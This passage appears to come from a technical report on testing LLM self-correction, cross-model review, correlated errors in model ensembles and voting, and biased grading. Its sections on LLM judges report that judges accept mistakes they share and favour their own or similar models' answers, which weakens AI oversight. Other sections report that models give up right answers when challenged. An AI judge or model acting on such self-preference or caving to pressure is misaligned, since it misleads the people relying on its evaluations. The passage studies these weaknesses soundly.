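Kamoi and colleagues ask researchers to use a strong correction prompt before reporting that correction failed. Zhang tried five prompt wordings with 11 models on BoolQ, and average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a neutral prompt that told the model to keep its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, and fell more with prompts that pushed models to change their answers.

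The software can also hide what a reviewer does. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo 3 7B got the same 533 GSM8K problems right before and after review. Review corrected no wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. The model had explicitly kept 869 answers, and the software had kept another 432 by default. A tester should therefore count both the changes a reviewer proposes and the changes the software accepts.

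### Finding mistakes and fixing them

A reviewer may fail to notice a mistake or fail to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple artificial tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistaken step, if any, in each. They then asked five models to identify that step or report that there was no mistake. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. On the four tasks that people labelled, annotators without special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly, so the mistakes were not hard to spot.

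To test how well mistakes could be fixed, Tyen and colleagues told the software where the first mistake was. The software deleted that step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 continued from there. As a control, the software restarted from a random step. On puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, restarting at the mistake fixed 43.9% of wrong answers, and restarting at a random step fixed 20.4%. Nearly half of the fixes might therefore have come from trying again.

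Tyen and colleagues conclude that models can correct their mistakes once they know where the mistakes are. Their own results only partly support this, since most wrong answers stayed wrong in all five tasks. The effect of correction also depends on the starting accuracy. At the rates of correction and damage seen in the object-tracking puzzles, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The damage rate of 6.7% comes from only three of 45 right answers becoming wrong, so the second prediction is especially rough.

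A model can also repair an answer without detecting the mistake. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude identified only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, but repaired 43 when asked to correct them. When the prompt also gave the location of the mistake, it repaired only 19. A revision is partly a new attempt at the problem, and a hint that points to one step may keep the model closer to its original solution. A test of a reviewer should therefore include an arm in which the writer revises without review, like the isolated-revision controls used for debate.

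A different model probably helps most with finding mistakes. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B correctly identified another model's flawed reasoning as flawed 44.1% of the time, but its own only 17.3%. However, all the reasoning in this comparison was flawed, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. To compare reviewers properly, a tester also needs to know how often each one rejects sound work. The other model's mistakes may also have been easier to spot.

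How much damage criticism does depends heavily on the model receiving it. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models by challenging their answers with arguments written by themselves or by one another. How often a model gave up a right answer depended more on which model was challenged than on which model wrote the argument, and it varied greatly even among models with similar accuracy. A reviewer that works well with one writer may therefore do much more damage with another, so a company that replaces the writer in its product should measure the damage rate again.

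### Retests on newer models

Newer language models can now correct their own reasoning on some tasks where answers are easy to check, and their results clearly improve. On many other tasks, review changes little or still makes results worse.

The best evidence for improvement comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026). They tested recent models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which a model must choose true or false for each variable so that a long logical formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find but is simple to check. After self-correction, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%.

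On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku's score barely changed, from 35.0% to 34.5%, because it repaired 20% of its wrong answers but damaged 38% of its right ones. On SAT, it repaired about 74% of its wrong answers and damaged none of its right ones. Stav and colleagues also had language models rate how easy answers were to verify in each part of BBEH, and the parts rated easier tended to show larger gains.

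Revision also helped on tasks other than SAT. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0% on the BBEH questions without answer options, and from 13.5% to 20.0% on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with voting or extra attempts, so their results show that a second pass can help but not whether it is the best use of the computation. For SAT, a short program could check each solution and prompt the model for another until one worked.

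Lee and colleagues found much smaller effects on their broader set of problems. Of 11 proprietary reasoning models, nine improved over five versions, but none by more than 2.6 percentage points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. Most of the first answers failed, so high starting accuracy can't explain the small gains. But the strict pass mark hides some progress, because an answer that goes from meeting six of ten criteria to nine still fails.

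Reasoning models may gain little from a further review because they have already checked their work. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasoning of eight such models on mathematics problems and counted everything after a model's first possible answer as reflection. This reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the answer the model already had.

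Other retests show larger gains that are harder to trust. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several correction methods using about 100 questions from each benchmark. Self-Refine raised the average score on the GPQA science questions from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA normally gives four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A first score below that suggests a problem with the prompt or the grading, which a second attempt could fix without any better reasoning. The paper found only marginal gains for reasoning models.

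Zhang's results are more negative. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially solved 92.5% of the GSM8K problems, then corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones. We would expect this from the formula at such high accuracy. However, a token limit cut off about half of the model's first reasoning, so this isn't a clean test of the model's ability.

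Some newer models are much harder to talk out of a right answer. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) challenged ten models with questions like the one in its title, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven wrong answers and changed two right ones to wrong after the same question, so its total of right answers rose from 169 to 174. Another model's total fell from 133 to 67. Gemini 3 Pro is about a year old, and today's best models may be even steadier, but a buyer can't assume that every current model is steady.

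### Feedback from running code

Much of the difficulty is knowing which answers to leave alone. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict, from the first answer, whether a revision would help. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when it revised only the answers the classifier selected. Zhang could not confirm that the training and test questions were separate in every run, so the idea is promising but not established.

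Running a program against tests gives much better information. A failed test shows that something is wrong, and often includes the input that caused the failure and the correct output. A passed test is a reason to leave the program alone, which keeps the damage rate low. Unlike an answer key, tests can be available in real use, because programmers write them as part of their work. They become oracle labels only if the benchmark also uses them for grading and a real user would not have them.

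Even then, the model may not benefit from reading the error messages. Knowing that the program failed and trying again may be enough. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates these possibilities with three small Qwen coding models. After a failure, the model in one arm starts again without the old program. In a placebo arm, it is given the failed program but not the real test output, and in a third arm it is given both. Starting again without the old program worked better than repairing it. But every arm stopped as soon as a program passed, so even the first arm used the tests to select which programs to keep.

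*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports better results for repair with larger models. It compared up to five attempts with error messages against five independent samples on HumanEval. Repair did as well or better for three of the four models, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The exception was the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, perhaps because a model has to be fairly capable to make good use of an error message. The two methods also used different temperatures, so some of the difference may not be due to feedback.

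Search can help in a similar way, but corrected answers that used search are often compared unfairly with first answers that didn't. Tie and colleagues tested a method called Reflexion on HotpotQA, another set of multi-hop questions. Average accuracy was 80.8% before correction, 69.5% after correction without outside tools and 88.0% after correction with them. The first answers came from ordinary prompting, so a model that could search before answering might have matched the 88.0%.

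For a coding product in which model B reviews model A's work and runs the tests, an experiment with four conditions would separate the effect of B from the effect of the tests. A would review its own program with and without test results, and B would review the same program with and without them. If A does as well as B when both have the test results, the customer needs a way to run tests but not a second model.

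## Measuring whether the models fail on the same tasks

A second model can correct the first only on tasks where it doesn't make the same mistake. Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run side by side, and a voting program selects the majority's output. If the teams make different mistakes, two correct versions outvote a faulty one. Interest in the method has revived because language models write programs cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

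Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, reported that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

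Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson describe it as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Voting may therefore still help, but nobody can calculate how much by multiplying the versions' failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare.

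Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for all of them. The same could be true of models with no training data in common. Suppose one task in ten is hard, and three models each fail on 55% of the hard tasks and 5% of the others, so each fails on 10% of tasks overall. Even if the models fail independently on any given task, a majority vote fails on 6.4% of tasks, compared with 2.8% if all tasks were equally difficult.

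### How often models make the same mistake

The broadest evidence on language models comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares more than 350 models, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, and measures how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, Stanford's leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

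This statistic shows how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, but a vote also depends on how often both are wrong. When two of three models are wrong and the third is right, the wrong answer wins if the two agree, and the vote is a three-way tie if they don't.

Choosing a second model from another developer reduces agreement only slightly. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with a larger rise in agreement, about 5.5 points, even after controlling for company. The most accurate models, which a buyer would most like to combine, therefore tend to make the most similar mistakes.

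Faulty answer keys may explain part of that trend. If the key is wrong, accurate models will all give the same correct answer, and the grading program will mark them all wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their recorded errors. But Kim, Garg and colleagues also found strongly correlated errors when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task scored against human ratings rather than an answer key.

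In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up easily, and collected about 2.5 million estimates. Overestimates and underestimates mostly didn't cancel out. About 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors came from a component that all its answers to a question shared, and averaging 30 copies of a model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. Different models also tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions for possible mistakes in the answer key, and removing them made little difference to the results.

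### What shared failures do to a vote

Suppose three models each fail on 10% of tasks, and some of those failures hit all three at once. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable*, a study led from the University of Hull, use a formula from safety engineering for this situation. Let *f* be each model's failure rate and *s* the share of its failures that all the models have in common. The shared failures occur on a fraction *c* = *sf* of tasks. On the remaining tasks, each model fails independently at a rate *r* = (*f* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). The majority of three therefore fails at a rate of

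*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*r*² − 2*r*³).

If half the failures are shared, *c* is 0.05 and *r* is about 0.053, so the vote fails on 5.8% of tasks. The table gives results for other values and for five models.

| Share of each model's failures that all share | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
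| 75% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| All | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Adding models removes only the failures that the models don't share. If half the failures are shared, going from three models to five lowers the failure rate by 0.7 percentage points, and no number of models would bring it below 5%.

The combining step can also fail, which the calculation so far ignores. The software may misread an answer's format, lose a late reply or handle a tie badly. If a language model does the combining, it can also write a wrong answer from good drafts. Let *v* be the failure rate of the combining step. The whole system fails at a rate of *v* plus (1 − *v*) times the vote's own failure rate, which is always at least *v*. A combining step that fails 1% of the time raises the example's failure rate from 5.8% to 6.7%. One that fails 5% of the time raises it to 10.5%, slightly worse than using one model.

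### The co-failure rate

Two models' accuracy scores aren't enough to work out how often they fail on the same questions. In the invented 500-question test, model A failed on 100 questions and model B on 78. The number that both failed could be anywhere from 0 to 78, and would be about 16 if their failures were independent. If both failed on 50, software that sent each question to the better model for it could get at most 450 right, 28 more than B alone.

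The central measurement in Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, is the co-failure rate, the share of tasks on which every model in the setup is wrong. If a system always outputs one of its members' answers, as voting, routing and most cascades do, its accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the co-failure rate. The most it can gain over its best member is the share of tasks the best member gets wrong, minus the co-failure rate.

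Chen measured the rate across 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model scored 83.6%. All 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the problems, so the ceiling was 94.8%, which is 11.2 points above the best model.

#### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

Researchers often report the average correlation between pairs of models' errors instead. That correlation determines the co-failure rate for two models with known accuracies, but not for three or more. A small example based on Chen's proof shows this. Three models answer four yes-or-no questions in two scenarios.

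| Question | Wrong models, scenario 1 | Wrong models, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both scenarios, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the correlation between every pair is zero. But the co-failure rate, the share of questions that all the models get wrong, is 0% in the first scenario and 25% in the second.

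The example also shows why a low co-failure rate doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote. In the first scenario, each question has at least one model that answers it correctly, yet the vote gets only question 1 right. In the second, the vote gets three out of four right, the most the ceiling allows. The co-failure rate limits how much a system could gain, but measuring how much it does gain requires testing the system.

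Chen also measured how much predictions based on pairs of models underestimate shared failures on real data. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.1% of problems, but they did so on 5.2%. Using each pair's own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. In random groups of AI models, there was no gap for groups of two, and the gap grew steadily with group size. A small set of problems that every model fails would produce this pattern, because those problems barely affect each pair's correlation.

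The choice of correlation also matters. An earlier version of Chen's analysis treated right and wrong as ordinary ones and zeros, and its predicted rate was 32 times too low. In the corrected analysis, the predicted rate was about 2.5 times too low, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.7 to 3.4.

#### Estimating the rate from graded tasks

To estimate the co-failure rate, a tester runs every model on the same tasks, grades the answers and counts the tasks that all the models failed. There are usually few such tasks, so the estimates are imprecise. The table gives Chen's results. GPQA-Diamond appears twice because Chen also asked some of its science questions without the answer options.

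| Test | Models | Tasks that all models failed | Co-failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Hardest level of the same kind of problem | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0% to 3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, no options given | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

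Even a wide interval for the co-failure rate can show that combining models isn't worthwhile. On MATH-500, the rate is unlikely to be below 3.0%, so voting or routing among these models could beat the best one by at most about 13.4 points. If a gain of that size wouldn't cover the system's cost, there is no reason to build it. Estimating a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,800 graded tasks.

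The multiple-choice result is misleadingly good. If 18 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them were wrong would be only 0.6%. A question that none of them could answer would therefore almost never count as a joint failure, even though no system could identify the correct guess. Without the options, all the models failed on the same ten of the 79 questions. Language models graded these answers, and the count ranged from three to 19 depending on how strict the grading rule was.

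Some joint failures may also be unrelated to the models' knowledge. Reasoning models were already scoring above 95% on MATH-500 in early 2025, so a best score of 83.6% looks low. Chen left out models sold purely for reasoning, which may partly explain the low score, but length limits or the grading program may also have caused some of the failures. Every task that all the models fail is worth reading, because a wrong answer key, a missing document or an answer in an unexpected format can make them all appear to fail.

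The rate also depends on which models are included and on the particular set of answers they gave. Adding a model can lower the rate but never raise it, even if the new model is only right occasionally by guessing. A company that plans to combine three models should count the failures of those three, because a rate for 67 models is a poor guide to the rate for its own three.

#### Systems that write a new answer

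The ceiling doesn't apply to systems that can produce an answer that none of their members gave. In the debate experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, teams of Qwen agents scored well above the ceiling set by their first answers on the GSM-Hard benchmark, whether or not the agents read one another's work. Cross-model review and merging can also beat the ceiling, because the final model may write a new answer. For these systems, the co-failure rate of the drafts measures only how much the last step would have to correct.

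Where the ceiling applies, reaching it is usually the harder problem. In a test of 15 models on several easier benchmarks, Chen found that a perfect router would have beaten the best model by 4.4 points. Four real routers achieved almost none of that gain, and two did worse than always using the best model. One of the four, GPT-5-mini, read each question along with a description of every model's strengths, and sent every question to the model that was best overall. The wording of a question is apparently of very little use in predicting which model will get it right.

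### Comparing the vote with its best member

When models differ widely in ability, the weaker ones can outvote the strongest. Chen tried all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored two points lower than the group's best member on the easier benchmarks and ten points lower on MMLU-Pro.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a larger group, testing 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law.

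| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Gemini alone got about 19 more questions right than the vote did, and three other models also beat the vote. Luck in picking the top scorer can't explain much of Gemini's advantage, because its lead over every other model was statistically significant. A company could still advertise voting as an improvement, because the vote scored almost ten points above the average model.

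Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That must have lowered the vote's accuracy, but so did giving a model with 57.7% accuracy the same weight as one with 90.5%. A vote among the four strongest models, which all scored above 85%, would show how much of the problem remains without the weaker ones.

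They also read too much into the 98.4% figure when they conclude from it that the models collectively know the answers. On 22 questions, only one to three models were right. Random guessing would produce 3.75 right answers per question on average, so some of those right answers were probably luck. Some of the five questions that every model missed were also unfair tests. One asked about a document that the models never received, another was ambiguous, and a third depended on a point that legal scholars dispute.

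#### A vote on chemical hazards

In the Hull study, Tunctürk and colleagues compared a vote among three models with the best of the three. Each model read images of a European Chemicals Agency page and listed the hazard statements, the standard warnings that apply to a substance. The researchers ran each model ten times on nine substances. The vote kept each statement that a majority had reported, and an answer counted as right only if the whole list was correct.

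The last column of the table shows an estimate of how often each system would fail if 20% of the substances had one hazard statement and 80% had more. The ranges come from using different starting assumptions in the statistical method.

| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, two or more | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
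| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote of the three | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote was far better than the two weaker models and corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. But GPT-5-mini alone made no mistakes, so the experiment gives no reason to add the other two if a buyer already knows which model is best. A vote could still be useful to a buyer who doesn't know that, or who worries that an update will make the best model worse.

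The vote's only failure came from the software that combines the models' answers. After a server error removed Gemini's answer, the voting software required the two remaining models to agree. One of them left out a statement, so the software dropped it. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that if the voting software failed on 5% of requests, the whole system would fail on between 8.3% and 10.8%, about the same as Gemini alone.

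Nine substances are too few to measure shared failures. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, we would expect both to fail in about three runs, and there were no such runs. But all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. Among the seven substances with two or more statements, there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap even if the failures were unrelated. The ranges in the table are also narrower than they should be, because the method treats ten runs on one substance as ten separate tests.

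#### The mix of tasks in real use

The study accounts for the difference between a test set and real use more carefully than most. It estimates a failure rate for each type of input, then weights the rates by how common each type will be in use. These weights can affect the overall failure rate as much as the choice of model. If half of the substances, rather than a fifth, had a single hazard statement, the failure rate calculated from Gemini's runs would fall from 8.1% to 5.1%.

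Co-failure rates also need to be adjusted for the share of requests that are difficult. Suppose a group of models fails together on 1% of routine requests and 15% of difficult ones. On a benchmark with 10% difficult requests, the co-failure rate would be 2.4%. For a customer whose requests are half difficult, it would be 8%.

Tunctürk and colleagues chose the 20/80 mix instead of measuring it. They recommend estimating it from a log of real requests and carrying the uncertainty into the final figure. When they let the share of single-statement substances vary between 5% and 35%, the predicted range for the vote widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Their categories would be awkward to use with a log, though, because the number of hazard statements is part of the answer. A company would need to sort requests by something it can see in advance, such as the size of the molecule.

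### The dispute over mixing different models

If copies of one model share most of their failures, mixing different models should do better. The best-known case for this is *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method that Wunderlich and colleagues later tried with copies of one model. In the 2024 paper, different models wrote the drafts. The paper tested the system on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares responses to 805 everyday instructions with GPT-4's own. Using only open models, the system won 65.1% of comparisons, while GPT-4o won 57.5%.

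To test whether the variety of models mattered, Wang and colleagues kept the final combining model the same and changed the drafts. Drafts from six different models scored 61.3%, and six drafts from one model scored 56.7%. The apparent advantage of mixing depends on which model supplied the six drafts. Another table in the paper lists the score with each model as the source of drafts. Qwen1.5-110B has exactly 56.7%, so it was probably the one in the comparison. WizardLM has 63.8%, higher than the mixture.

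*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) directly challenges the practice of mixing different models. Its method, Self-MoA, combines several samples from the strongest model. With the same model combining the drafts, Self-MoA scored 65.7% using six WizardLM drafts, compared with 59.1% for a mixture of six models.

They then tried 13 mixtures of three small models, one each specialising in general knowledge, code and mathematics. Self-MoA beat all 13 on each subject when it used the specialist for that subject. When the questions were pooled and Self-MoA had to use one model throughout, the best mixture narrowly beat it, 60.0% to 59.7%.

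Across these experiments, both the average accuracy of the drafts and their variety were associated with better results. Accuracy mattered more, particularly for code, where a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for the same increase in variety. Mixing models therefore helps only if the second model adds enough variety to make up for any loss of accuracy.

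Even when two models are about equally accurate alone, a test of mixing them can show a gain or a loss depending on which model is the control. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B both score about 66% alone on general-knowledge questions. Three drafts from each gave 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six drafts from Qwen and 71.3% for six from Llama.

#### Evidence in favour of mixing

*Do We Truly Need So Many Samples* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control and still found a benefit. The control drew a fixed number of samples from one model and used self-consistency. The paper's method, ModelSwitch, divides the same number of samples equally between two models. If all of the first model's samples agree, the system returns that answer without sampling the second model. Otherwise, it samples the second model and takes a weighted vote.

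On MathBench, a set of mathematics questions, a weighted vote over samples from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 79.7%, with up to 16 samples per question. Voting alone, Gemini scored 75.3% and GPT-4o mini 72.7%. The pair also beat the better model's vote on the other five benchmarks, and it used 34% fewer samples than the budget allowed because it often stopped early. This is some of the best evidence that a second model can provide a gain that more samples from the first can't. However, the models are old, and the weighted vote depends on each model's past performance, which a user would have to measure first.

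The paper's most eye-catching result deserves less weight because it compares a version with three models and a budget of 15 samples to the best single model answering only once. The three-model version scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, 10.2 points more than the single model.

In the study of 67 models, Chen also tested mixing models of roughly similar quality, using six that scored between 74% and 86.5%. Three samples from the best model tended to fail on the same MMLU-Pro questions, with a correlation of 0.80 between their errors. Between different models, the correlation was 0.42. Combining answers from three different models beat combining three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average, even though some of the models in the mixture were weaker.

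That result is encouraging but fragile. The advantage appeared in all 60 splits of the data, but the splits reuse the same answers, so they aren't independent confirmations. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, another way of combining the answers also gave a smaller gain that wasn't statistically significant.

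Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams of copies of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they examined was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Mixing models tends to do worse than using only the best one when that model is clearly strongest, but it can do better by a few points when several models are about equally good and fail on different tasks. Most of the mixed debate teams described earlier were too uneven in ability to benefit.

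A company that wants to mix models should therefore choose them as a group. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent, and show that it can fail if they aren't. Their method starts with one model and repeatedly adds whichever one contributes the most new information about the right answers. On two sets of exam questions and one set of film reviews, this method beat picking the most accurate models.

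Turkmen and colleagues also calculate how much error would remain with an unlimited number of equally correlated models. Chen measured an underlying correlation of 0.78 on MATH-500. At that correlation, if each model is wrong 10% of the time, Turkmen's formula gives an error rate of 7.3% even with a perfect way of combining the models. Chen objects that the statistical model behind the formula underestimates how often large groups fail together. A buyer choosing among a few models can avoid relying on the formula by counting how often the models fail together on tasks that weren't used to choose the group.

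## Grading the results without favouring one side

Random grading mistakes make a test less precise, but mistakes that fall mostly on one side can create a false gain. Suppose a single model and a multi-model setup both answer 80% of questions correctly, but the grading program fails to read 5% of the single model's right answers and only 1% of the multi-model setup's. The recorded scores are then 76.0% and 79.2%, so the multi-model setup appears to lead by 3.2 points.

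The table lists the main ways of grading, starting with the most trustworthy for this purpose.

| Method | Suitable for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A program compares the answer with a key | Numbers, multiple-choice letters | Mistakes in the key, right answers in an unexpected format |
| A program runs the submitted code on tests | Software | Bugs the tests don't cover, correct code that runs too slowly |
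| Experts grade without knowing which system wrote what | Open-ended work | Differences too small for experts to agree on |
| A language model grades (an LLM judge) | Almost anything, at low cost | Mistakes it would make itself, and its own preferences for certain authors, lengths and positions |

### Faults in grading programs

Before publishing the study of 67 models, Chen found a fault in the program that extracted answers from the models' replies. The program took the first option letter as the answer, so it could misread a reply that discussed option A before choosing option C. Its accuracy figure for Llama 4 Maverick was wrong by 26 percentage points, and the average error across the models was five points. Most of the gains from multi-model setups in this report are smaller than that. Chen had saved the replies, so regrading them with a corrected program required no new model calls.

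Such faults can easily look like the benefit of a second model, because the last step of a multi-model setup often tidies up a rambling answer. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, for example, the reviewer cleaned up stray formatting marks.

Empty replies, which distorted some of the debate results, also occurred when Chen asked science questions without answer options. Some reasoning models used their whole 2,048-token limit on hidden reasoning. Chen repeated those calls with limits of 8,192 and then 16,384 tokens. The number of questions with usable results from all 18 models rose from 29 to 79.

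Tests that run code need checking too. For the programming contests, Chen kept only problems where the grading software accepted a solution known to be correct, which left 63 of 140. Most of the others had no short Python solution to check. The software used a median of 20 tests per problem and allowed three times the official time limit, because the contest had set its limits for C++, a faster language. A program can still pass 20 tests and contain a bug. Tests like these also don't measure whether code is readable or secure, so they can miss a real benefit of review or show one that doesn't exist.

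### How much human graders agree

Essays, research reports and medical advice rarely have an answer key. The best graders are usually experts who don't know which system wrote each answer, but even careful people often disagree. Researchers commonly measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if two graders always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured kappa for parents who judged whether AI replies handled risks to children acceptably. Pairs of parents gave the same verdict 78% of the time, and kappa was 0.52. This implies that they would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

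In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), language researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The two researchers whose work met the study's quality criteria agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. When graders agree this little, a small gain may depend on who graded the answers, and a test with only one expert can't show whether it does.

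### When the judge shares the reviewer's mistakes

Human grading is slow and expensive, so many tests of open-ended work use LLM judges. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept mistakes that it would make itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves, using nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. The models answered in their own words, and each judge marked the answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which showed how accurate each model was and how similar its answers were to the judge's, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce.

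As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%, so the judge ranked the two in the wrong order. Across the nine judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Some of that correlation exists because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

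Using the reviewer as the judge can greatly inflate the measured benefit of a review. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right, and reviewer B changes 20 of its answers, correcting ten wrong ones and damaging ten right ones. The true score is still 80. If B also grades the results and its judgments stay the same, it will accept the 80 drafts it left alone and all 100 final answers. The measured gain will be 20 points because B counts the ten answers it damaged as repairs. A different judge that makes only some of B's errors would produce a smaller false gain.

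Giving the judge a reference answer removes much of the problem, because the judge then only has to check whether two answers mean the same thing. Chen did this for the science questions that had no answer options, and did not use any of the five judges to grade its own model's answers. Pairs of judges agreed well, with kappas from 0.73 to 0.92. But judges that agree can all be wrong, and Chen did not check their verdicts against human ones.

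### Telling self-preference from real quality

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, too highly. It is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may actually be better.

One solution is to compare different judges' verdicts on the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without the models' names. To measure a judge's bias, the researchers took the average rank its answer received from the other seven judges and subtracted the rank the judge gave its own answer. The table shows three of the judges, with average ranks calculated from the published results (1 is best).

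| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other seven judges | Bias in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

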